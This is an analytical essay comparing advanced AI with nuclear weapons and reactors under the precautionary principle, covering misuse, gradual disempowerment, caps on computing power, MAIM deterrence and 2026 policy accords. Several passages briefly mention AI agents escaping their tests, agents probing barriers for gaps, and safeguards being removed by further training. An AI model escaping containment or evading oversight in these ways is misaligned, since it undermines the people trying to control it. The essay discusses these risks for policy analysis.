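People could also use AI to do worldwide harm on purpose. In October 2026, the Lancet commission listed 17 leading threats to health and found that only two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century, though it considers both unlikely. Common Dreams reports that the commission's AI routes include bioweapons, AI-controlled nuclear weapons, ransomware aimed at health and financial institutions worldwide, and loss of control, although loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

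The commission also estimated that the world could lose about 10.4 billion years of healthy life to malicious AI by 2100 and 9.35 billion to nuclear conflict, according to a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026). These estimates don't support the article's headline, which claims that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. If everyone now alive lost 40 healthy years, the total would be about 330 billion, so 10.4 billion must represent either a much smaller disaster or a large one weighted by a low probability. The AI estimate is also theoretical, because no malicious AI event has yet harmed the whole world, and the forecasters who worked with the commission disagreed widely, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

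The most direct evidence of attempted misuse comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company described five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used its Claude models in ways that might support bioweapons work, 凤凰网 reports. In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a research proposal on mutations that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic said such research could also lead to better vaccines, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case shows that people bring dangerous questions to AI models, but not that this person wanted a weapon or that Claude's help would have been enough to make one. Chikungunya also spreads through mosquitoes and rarely kills.

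A pathogen that passed easily between people would score much worse on propagation. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new ones in the 20th round of infection. A small release may therefore not stay small, and Taleb and colleagues make the same objection to small plantings of genetically modified crops. They also say that very deadly pathogens tend to die out because they kill their hosts too quickly to spread. This limit is weaker for diseases that have just crossed over from other animals, and presumably for engineered ones too.

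Cyberattacks can spread just as fast but are easier to recover from. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage, yet most of the victims were working again within weeks. An attack on many countries' power grids at once could kill far more people, but it would be ruin only if those countries could never repair their grids.

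Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters and browsers can still catch the fraud. This argument is convincing for crimes that happen thousands of times a day, because defenders learn from their failures, but it is less reassuring for a pandemic, which a single failure could cause.

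AI could also cause harm as far-reaching as a nuclear arsenal's by making nuclear war more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND's researchers thought that strict safeguards currently stop AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more worried about the people who make the decisions. They argue that present systems could speed up a crisis and give leaders more information than they can handle. AI Frontiers similarly expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, but not to start one itself.

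### Gradual dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose power without any attack or rebellion. In its scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. Until now, institutions have had to look after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need shrinks, people could lose the means to make institutions serve them. The paper traces the worry back to Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", an imagined civilisation that is technically brilliant but has no conscious beings left in it.

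Kasirzadeh describes a related path, which she calls accumulative risk. In it, disinformation, surveillance, job losses and cyberattacks each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that several AI systems could interact in a way that destabilises markets or infrastructure faster than people can respond, even if none of the systems has a harmful goal.

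Something like this happened on a small scale in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive share prices down by about 9% in minutes. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. The episode is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's errors and that a simple barrier can work.

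The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only the beginning of the route, where people hand over more work to AI. It's hard to find anything from those years that shows a society becoming unable to take the work back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and many people to move into jobs supervising AI. The Modern War Institute also expects slow change, citing electricity and the internet as examples. Slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but they may also get used to it.

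### Reading the AI column

Worldwide reach is the easiest of the AI entries to defend, since a pathogen could reach every country. But worldwide use of a technology doesn't necessarily create a risk of worldwide harm. Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination, which billions of people have received, because they see no systemic risk in it.

AI does resemble the monoculture they object to in farming. A field of genetically identical potatoes can die of a single disease, as happened in Ireland in the 1840s. If millions of businesses rely on copies of a few models, a flaw in one model could appear everywhere at once. The harm would come from a shared weakness rather than spread from one business to the next, but the result could look much the same.

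AI's weakest score is on irreversibility. Misuse and unauthorised actions by agents are the routes with the best evidence, and people could repair the damage they have done so far. There is least evidence for the routes that would be permanent by definition, such as a lasting loss of control. A severe engineered pandemic falls in between, since it could kill a large share of humanity and still leave enough people to recover.

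The last criterion is difficult to apply to AI because it isn't clear what a small quantity of AI would be. It could mean few copies, few users or limited abilities. One copy of a very capable system may be more dangerous than a billion copies of a weak translation program. The number and size of reactors are a reasonable guide to their danger, but for AI, ability probably matters more than the number of copies, and nobody knows at what level of ability the danger would begin.

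Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory to calculate from. Taleb and colleagues could accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, since their rule applies whether or not anyone knows the probability. They would still need to show that the risk is genuine, which means arguing about the disputed entries.

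### Agency, limits and benefits

A warhead makes no decisions, and the Modern War Institute points out that even the Cold War fear of an accidental doomsday device concerned a simple object. Keeping nuclear weapons safe is therefore mostly a matter of controlling people, while AI developers also have to control a system that might outwit them. This difference particularly affects propagation. An ocean can stop a forest fire, which doesn't look for a way across, but an AI agent might search for gaps in whatever barrier its developers build.

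Agency can also make AI safer than a bomb. A model can refuse a request, as Claude did with the virus proposal, whereas a warhead will explode for anyone who can operate it. How much this helps depends on who has the model, because, as Klyman and Piliero note, people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

The physics of a blast is also well known, and the cube-root law limits what any one warhead can do. We know of no comparable law for AI, so the limit on its harm is unknown, though it might turn out to be low. This contrast applies only to a single warhead. Scientists still disagree widely about the soot from a nuclear war, so in this respect AI is more like an arsenal than a single bomb.

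It may be hard to notice when AI has become more dangerous. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute doubts that the first superintelligent system will leave an equivalent trace, and people may recognise it only gradually.

AI's benefits are more like those of nuclear power than those of the bomb. Common Dreams reports that the Lancet commission calls AI's potential to improve health "enormous". This would count heavily in AI's favour under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it counts for nothing under the 2014 rule if ruin is a genuine possibility. Taleb and colleagues compare promoting genetically modified crops as a cure for hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also suggest looking for a safer way to get the same benefit, such as adding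 vitamins to food instead of growing rice with an added gene. The equivalent for AI might be narrow systems that can design drugs and do little else.

### Finding worldwide effects before use

Nuclear scientists checked for one possible worldwide effect in advance. In 1942, Edward Teller, later a critic of nuclear winter, suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

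The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could keep going only if the heating was faster. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a 1946 report. They deliberately assumed fusion rates that favoured ignition, and still found that the losses were greater than the gains. Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

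Arthur Compton, who had supervised much of the early research, reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. Bethe rejected the story and said ignition was impossible. Either way, the formula for accumulating risk would not have applied, because the doubt was about a fixed fact of physics and the first safe explosion removed most of that doubt.

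Another calculation went wrong in Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would hardly react, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

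By the cube-root law, a yield 2.5 times as high as expected extends the blast radius by only about 36%. The harm stayed regional even though the prediction was badly wrong. The bomb's designers made a best estimate, which one wrong assumption could spoil, while the ignition report estimated the worst case and had a margin for error.

Nobody checked for nuclear winter before using the bomb, and the first major paper on it came 38 years after Hiroshima. People had worried since the 1950s about what a thermonuclear war might do to the environment, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). But scientists recognised the danger from smoke only in the early 1980s, as Physics Today recounts, and by then the world had about 60,000 warheads.

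Hundreds of atmospheric nuclear tests hadn't revealed the problem, because governments held them in deserts and on remote islands, where there was little to burn. The danger came from the combination of weapons and cities. Taleb and colleagues argue more generally that controlled experiments can't reveal everything a new technology will do in a complex system. If they are right, testing one AI model in a laboratory may reveal little about what millions of agents would do while interacting with one another and with people.

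The discovery came late but still in time, since no nuclear war had happened in the meantime. Physics Today credits it with helping to persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. It also started a fierce scientific and political debate that lasted the rest of the decade, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024).

These cases are a reason to look for worldwide effects early, but they are weak evidence that AI has any. They are famous because the stakes were high, and nobody keeps a list of technologies that turned out to have no hidden worldwide effect. Nuclear winter is also still a prediction. Governments can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them on cities, but people use AI every day, so many of its harmful effects should become visible while they are still small.

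That last point is the best reason for optimism. Taleb and colleagues themselves favour small changes that people test in real use, and they give the internet and smartphone apps as examples of systems that grew this way. A change is small in this sense only if a mistake stays local. AI companies could say they meet this standard by releasing one model after another, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, as Klyman and Piliero note. A company may therefore expose a large part of the world to a new model before anyone has had time to learn much about it.

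### Is AI more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack liken today's AI to nuclear winter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They think comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In the excerpt published by CISAC, they add that the attack comparison dates from the early Cold War and ignores what people later learned about nuclear threats.

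They are right that AI's harm could be indirect. Most victims of a nuclear winter would live far from any explosion and die because harvests and trade had failed. AI could likewise hurt people who never use it, by weakening institutions they depend on. Kasirzadeh makes this argument more strongly than they do with their examples of disinformation and polarisation, because she explains how such damage could end in an irreversible collapse.

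The best objection is that the timing differs. A nuclear winter begins with a war that nobody could miss, the cold arrives within weeks, and no one can bring the soot back down. Disinformation and polarisation build up over years, and people can respond at any point. In that respect they are more like climate change. The Wall Street Journal contrasts climate change with nuclear winter, noting that climate change leaves people time to adapt and several ways to limit the damage.

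Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's more restrictive view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event rather than a series of events that are bad in total. But that is partly a matter of definition, and a society that declined slowly and never recovered would have lost just as much. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because time to respond makes permanent harm less likely. It would fail only if the people who needed to respond had already lost the power to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this, but nobody has yet observed it.

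## Does comparing AI with weapons change what precaution requires?

People who think AI is like a reactor and people who think it is like a bomb often make arguments of the same shape. The reassuring one goes like this:

1. A reactor accident does local harm.
2. Advanced AI is like a reactor.
3. So an AI accident would do local harm, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

The alarming one has the same steps:

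1. A large nuclear war could do worldwide harm that nobody could undo.
2. Advanced AI is like nuclear weapons.
3. So AI could do worldwide harm that nobody could undo, and the precautionary principle covers it.

The problem with both arguments is premise 2. AI resembles a reactor in that companies run it and sell something useful, and it resembles a bomb in that rival states want it and some of its makers fear it. But we can't work out from these similarities how far the harm from AI would spread. Either argument succeeds only if "like" means alike in how far the harm spreads and whether people can recover from it, and anyone who already knew that about AI wouldn't need the comparison.

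Without the comparison, the argument for a ruin verdict on AI is:

1. The precautionary principle covers any activity with a genuine risk of worldwide, irreversible harm.
2. Advanced AI has at least one route of its own to such harm.
3. So the principle covers advanced AI.

The disputed entries for AI in the scoring table all concern the second premise. To reject that premise, someone has to argue that each proposed route stops short of ruin, for instance because people would notice their growing dependence on AI in time to reverse it. Comparing AI with a bomb instead of a reactor doesn't support either that argument or the opposite one.

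AI could make a nuclear war more likely whether or not the two technologies have anything in common. Governments could reduce this particular risk by cutting their nuclear arsenals, without restricting AI.

### When a likeness counts as evidence

A reasonable defence of the comparison is that an analogy may be some of the best evidence available when the mechanisms are unknown. In 1950, nobody could have described nuclear winter, so anyone who insisted on a mechanism would have concluded that nuclear weapons posed no such danger. Someone who reasoned loosely that very powerful technologies tend to have effects their makers didn't plan would have been closer to the truth.

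The strength of the evidence from comparing AI with nuclear weapons depends on which features they share. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that the shared features must be causally connected to the feature people want to predict. Rivalry passes this test in part. It makes developers hurry and test less, which leads to more accidents, but it doesn't make those accidents worldwide or permanent.

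Suppose someone gives AI a 2% chance of having a route to ruin. They also think that the features AI shares with nuclear weapons are three times as common among technologies with such a route as among those without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to just under 6%, which is a large change in a cost-benefit analysis. However, the factor of three is a guess, since there are hardly any ruinous technologies to count.

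Other comparisons would lower the estimate. Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Anyone who revises the estimate because AI has been compared to the bomb should also take the comparison to electricity into account.

Taleb and colleagues accept reasoning from one case to another, and say their principle depends on having a "robust way to generalize". They compare genetically modified crops to diseases that have just jumped from animals to people and haven't yet become milder in their new host. They argue that a gene moved from a fish into a tomato similarly has no history of selection in tomatoes. Whether or not the biology is right, this analogy includes a mechanism that people can check. By that standard, the crops may be a better comparison for AI than anything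 nuclear, since people also copy AI models widely before seeing how they behave outside tests.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is therefore a good reason to look for ways AI could cause ruin and to raise one's estimate of that risk a little, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the risk is real.

### What would a ruin verdict demand?

If nuclear weapons are judged to pose a risk of ruin, precaution would require abolishing them or cutting arsenals so far that no war could cause a severe nuclear winter.

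The nuclear states have done neither. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined.

Supporters of AI could cite this as a precedent, since the world has lived with a potentially ruinous technology for decades. But survival so far is weak evidence of safety, as the yearly-risk figures for nuclear war showed, and the nuclear states may have been wrong to accept the risk.

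The nuclear states' best excuse for keeping their weapons is that none of them could end the danger by disarming alone. If the United States had disarmed in 1960, the Soviet arsenal would still have existed, and Soviet leaders would have had less reason to be careful with it. Similarly, an AI company can stop its own work, but that does little to reduce the risk if its competitors continue.

The 2014 paper recommends obstruction and inaction when ruin is possible. This is sensible advice for a regulator that can forbid a crop everywhere in its territory. But the paper doesn't address the problem of someone who can stop only their own part of a dangerous activity, and its advice is less useful to them.

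### Ruin on both sides

Suppose a government believes that building a very powerful AI system carries a 2% chance of ruin, while holding back and letting a rival build one carries a 3% chance. If ruin is infinitely costly, the expected losses are

0.02 × ∞ = ∞ and 0.03 × ∞ = ∞

The two options come out equally bad. The rule condemns both, and the government still has to choose one.

One repair is to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, and to use ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Under this rule, the government should build. But the rule requires estimates of probability, and the principle's main attraction was that nobody had to make them. If the true chance of ruin were 3% with building and 2% without, the government would have made the wrong choice, and it could not have found this out beforehand by experiment. People who want to build will also find it easy to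 believe that building is the cautious choice.

The 3% also assumes that the rival is certain to build. If the rival builds with probability q, and there is no risk when nobody builds, then

chance of ruin from abstaining = 3% × q

The risk from abstaining is below 2% whenever q is less than two-thirds. At q = 50% it is 1.5%, so abstaining is the safer choice. The case for building therefore depends as much on a forecast of the rival's behaviour as on anything about AI, and an agreement that makes the rival less likely to build can reverse the decision.

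If two governments both believe these figures, each should hold back if it expects the other to, and build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one goes after a rabbit instead, the other gets nothing. Kluth wants the United States and China to play this game, with the benefits of AI as the stag. This is more hopeful than the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither player gains by cheating on a partner who cooperates, so they mainly need to reassure each other. But if a leader cares more about winning than about the extra 2%, the game is no longer a Stag Hunt, and reassurance from the rival would only encourage him to build.

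The atomic bomb project began with a similar forecast. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about extremely powerful uranium bombs and the possibility that Germany was working on them. Gibbons recounts that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project no longer depended on the forecast, which had been reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be wrong.

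Taking the smaller risk each time doesn't keep people safe for long either. If every new generation of AI carries a 2% chance of ruin, the cumulative risk reaches 18% after ten generations and passes 50% at the 35th. The 2014 argument still holds on this point. Being slightly safer than a rival in each round is only a stopgap, so a government in this situation should want to get out of it altogether.

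Taleb and colleagues would probably deny that there are only two options. When others argue that the poor will starve without genetically modified crops, they reply that the United States turns more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, and that this corn could feed two-thirds of a billion people, so famine isn't the only alternative. For AI, the third option would be an agreement that nobody builds it. That is a good answer if governments can reach such an agreement. If they can't, the principle still doesn't rank a 2% risk against a 3% risk.

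### Tiny chances of ruin

Treating ruin as infinitely bad leads to a second problem. If any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, a chance of one in a trillion trillion does too. Almost anything people do might have a remote chance of leading to ruin, so the principle would seem to forbid everything, including doing nothing.

The 2014 paper replies that some risks are "practically of probability zero", including those of ordinary small actions, because life has survived so many of them. Critics say that by the paper's logic, people should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists until someone proves that it doesn't. The paper answers that even a real monster could only harm people in Loch Ness, and that a mere possibility of harm isn't enough to require precaution unless the harm could spread to the whole system.

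This gets rid of most of the silly cases, but it doesn't fit with treating ruin as infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues write that a rise in the chance of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30 is "not quite worrisome". That sounds right, but 10^-30 multiplied by infinity is still infinity. In practice, they seem to ignore risks of ruin below some cut-off and accept almost any sacrifice to avoid those above it, but they don't say where the cut-off is.

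In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would like to keep the risk from AI close to three in a million, the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set for the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. The 2% in the example is almost 7,000 times higher. A limit also has to apply to the total risk, because taking a three-in-a-million risk every day would add up to about a 10% risk over a century.

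AI can still look dangerous if extinction is treated as a finite loss rather than an infinite one. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 164 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who accepted that figure could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify very strict precautions. They could also rank a 2% risk below a 3% risk, which they couldn't do if both expected losses were infinite.

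### How many warheads would be safe?

States would accept a limit on quantity more easily than a ban. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen by around 83%, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But the soot from a war that used every warhead would have fallen by less, because states would hit the most crowded cities first and each further warhead would add less soot. If soot grows with the square root of the number of weapons, as one study assumes, it would have fallen by only about 58%.

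That study, *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018), examines how many weapons a state could use before the effects on the climate caused unacceptable damage at home. It makes assumptions that favour the attacker, namely that every weapon hits its target, nobody retaliates, there are no accidents, and the only harm to the attacker's own country is the loss of food.

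They first check that 100 warheads would be enough to deter the most populous country, which they take to be China. Earlier research estimated that 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Chinese cities would kill about 17 million people. They double this to 34 million, or about 2.5% of the population, and note that the First World War killed about 18 million people in all countries.

Next they suppose that the war reduces the world's food production by 10%, that trade and industry then collapse, and that farms return to pre-industrial yields. They estimate that this would kill 80% of people in Israel, 70% in China, 60% in Britain and North Korea, and 50% in India and Pakistan. France, Russia and the United States would have enough farmland to feed their own people.

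Finally, they use a computer model to estimate how many Americans would starve after the United States attacked somebody else.

| Warheads the United States uses | Soot | Expected starvation deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 Tg | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 Tg | 140,000 |
| 100 | 4 Tg | None |

Even if only 100 warheads were used, they expect food prices to rise so much that about 5% of Americans would be at serious risk of going hungry. They conclude that no state has a rational use for more than 100. To meet this limit, China would now have to give up about five-sixths of its warheads, and Russia and the United States would have to give up many more.

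The collapse of industry matters much more in these results than the cold does. Pearce and Denkenberger calculate that half of the British population would die from the loss of industry alone, and that the 10% fall in food production raises this only to 60%. They defend the assumption of industrial collapse by pointing out that many countries banned food exports in 2007 and 2008, when the world's food supply fell short by less than 1%. That is good evidence that trade in food would suffer, but weaker evidence that tractors and fertiliser factories would stop.

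The limit also depends on how powerful the weapons are. Pearce and Denkenberger cite an estimate that one American submarine with 144 warheads of 100 kilotons could produce about 23 Tg of soot, nearly six times the amount they assume for 100 weapons. They acknowledge the possible objections that attacks on missile silos would start fewer fires and that an enemy might destroy a small arsenal before its owner could use it. They suggest putting the 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft.

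A limit based on an attacker's own interests may not protect anyone else. Pearce and Denkenberger expect mass starvation in Africa and South Asia after a war that causes no starvation deaths in America. And if nine states had 100 warheads each, the world would have 900. Two earlier proposals are much stricter because they limit the world total. Robock and Toon argue for 100 weapons. Baum argues for 50, reasoning that the aim should be to avoid a permanent collapse of civilisation and that nobody knows how much cold would cause one.

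Baum also thought that 50 nuclear weapons might be too few for deterrence, and he proposed biological weapons as a substitute. According to Pearce and Denkenberger, this idea drew widespread criticism. The proposal clearly illustrates Taleb and colleagues' worry about trying to prevent one kind of ruin by adding something new.

Despite these disagreements, the studies treat nuclear weapons as the 2014 verdict treated reactors, as a technology with a safe quantity, though they differ on the number. Someone who thinks AI is like nuclear weapons might therefore conclude that the world needs a cap on AI rather than a ban.

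### Could there be a cap on AI?

Computing power is the easiest thing to cap, because developers can count the operations they use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though it doesn't forbid such models. The chip controls that Hatz reviews could help enforce a cap by letting governments limit each developer's computing power.

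Physics determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and that amount will be the same in fifty years, but the danger from a given amount of computing power grows as people find better methods. Suppose that a dangerous ability needs 10^27 operations today and that better algorithms halve that number every year. The requirement would fall below a cap of 10^25 in less than seven years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of more powerful AI worldwide, anticipated this in a 2023 article for *Time* by proposing a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years.

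A cap on capability would avoid this problem by restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as designing a pathogen or breaking out of a secure network. But developers usually find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and even then they may miss some abilities. Users can also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work, whereas a warhead in storage doesn't become more powerful.

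The 2014 paper describes another way to limit exposure, called the 1/n heuristic. Investors who divide their money equally among n funds give up some possible profit, but no single failure can ruin them. Taleb and colleagues would spread pollution across many different pollutants for the same reason. They add that this works best when the risks are independent, and that otherwise the total has to come down.

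Applied to AI, the heuristic favours many different models over copies of a few, so that one hidden flaw can't appear everywhere at once. But this would increase the risk if a single developer's mistake could cause ruin. If ten independent developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is almost 5%. Whether the world should have many AI developers or few therefore depends on which kind of accident is more likely, and the comparison with warheads doesn't help decide that.

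Setting a cap at a safe level requires knowing how harm depends on quantity. Researchers have a rough account of this for warheads, though they dispute the numbers, but nobody has proposed one for AI that others accept. A cap on AI might still be useful to gain time, but nobody could honestly call a particular number safe.

### A halt, sabotage or a race

The weapons comparison also fails to settle what governments should do, since people have used it to support policies that contradict one another.

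| Policy | Nuclear model | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A halt by treaty | The Baruch Plan and later arms control | Other countries can detect secret development |
| Threatened sabotage | Mutual assured destruction | Rivals can find and disable a project without starting a war |
| Racing to be first | The Manhattan Project | The winner can control what it builds |

Supporters of a halt can point to how much governments were willing to consider after 1945. Hatz writes that Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals that would normally have looked naive were taken seriously from 1944 to 1951. One was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities a treaty would forbid.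 Without a way to check compliance, they argue, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

They don't support a race either. They expect that if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would interfere before it succeeded. They also worry that leaders who had to choose between losing and risking everyone's death might take the risk.

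Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made an aggressive bid for superintelligence could expect rivals to disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort through physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would wait quietly while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. On this view, states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats more stable.

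Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state following MAIM would attack first, to stop a rival from finishing an AI project. The Israeli and American strikes on nuclear plants in Syria and Iran are closer precedents, but neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would hit a country that does.

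*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence would slow both sides down, and counts this in favour of MAIM over a race. But it warns that AI could make projects much better at resisting hacking and sabotage. If these covert methods stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

People can reasonably draw opposite lessons from Cold War deterrence. MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, but another proposal requires them to be safe from attack. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist.

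Supporters of racing to build advanced AI rely on the example of the first years of the nuclear age, when only one country had the bomb. Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins". This could be true if the main danger is that a hostile country gets AI first, but not if it is that nobody can control the system, because winning would then affect only where the accident happens and would not prevent it.

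The precautionary principle fits a halt best and racing worst, because a halt removes the dangerous activity without adding a new danger. MAIM falls in between, since it would stop the activity but could start a war that might itself bring ruin. A government would need to compare those two risks, and the infinite-cost rule gives it no way to do so.

### Slowing down in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Trump dismissed the claim that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead.

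Slowing down is a weaker demand than the ruin verdict, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time. If every generation of models carries a 2% risk, the total over ten generations is 18% whether they take ten years or twenty. If safety research halved the risk with each generation, the total would stay below 4%. Kluth says the purpose of the slowdown is to give regulators time to catch up, which would help only if they then made later models safer.

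The American government chose a milder approach. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The White House presented it together with an executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

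Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
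- By the same date, it will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

These measures are useful, and the controls respond directly to the summer's incidents in which AI agents got out of their tests. But the measures are more like supervising a reactor than controlling a weapon, and they are weaker than either. An American nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, whereas the companies in the accord hire their own auditors. The commitments also don't require a company to prove that a model is safe before building it, so they don't shift the burden of proof.

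The United States and China have also started to talk. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the first meeting by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they would keep competing.

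In the example with the 2% and 3% risks, talks like these are valuable if they make each government less certain that the other will build regardless. Nuclear history suggests that exchanging test methods will be the harder part. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that the more complex the safety technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked exposing secrets. Tests of advanced AI probably have this problem, since a government that shows how it checks a model for dangerous abilities may also reveal what its models can do. A warning channel requires much less trust, because each government can decide what to report.
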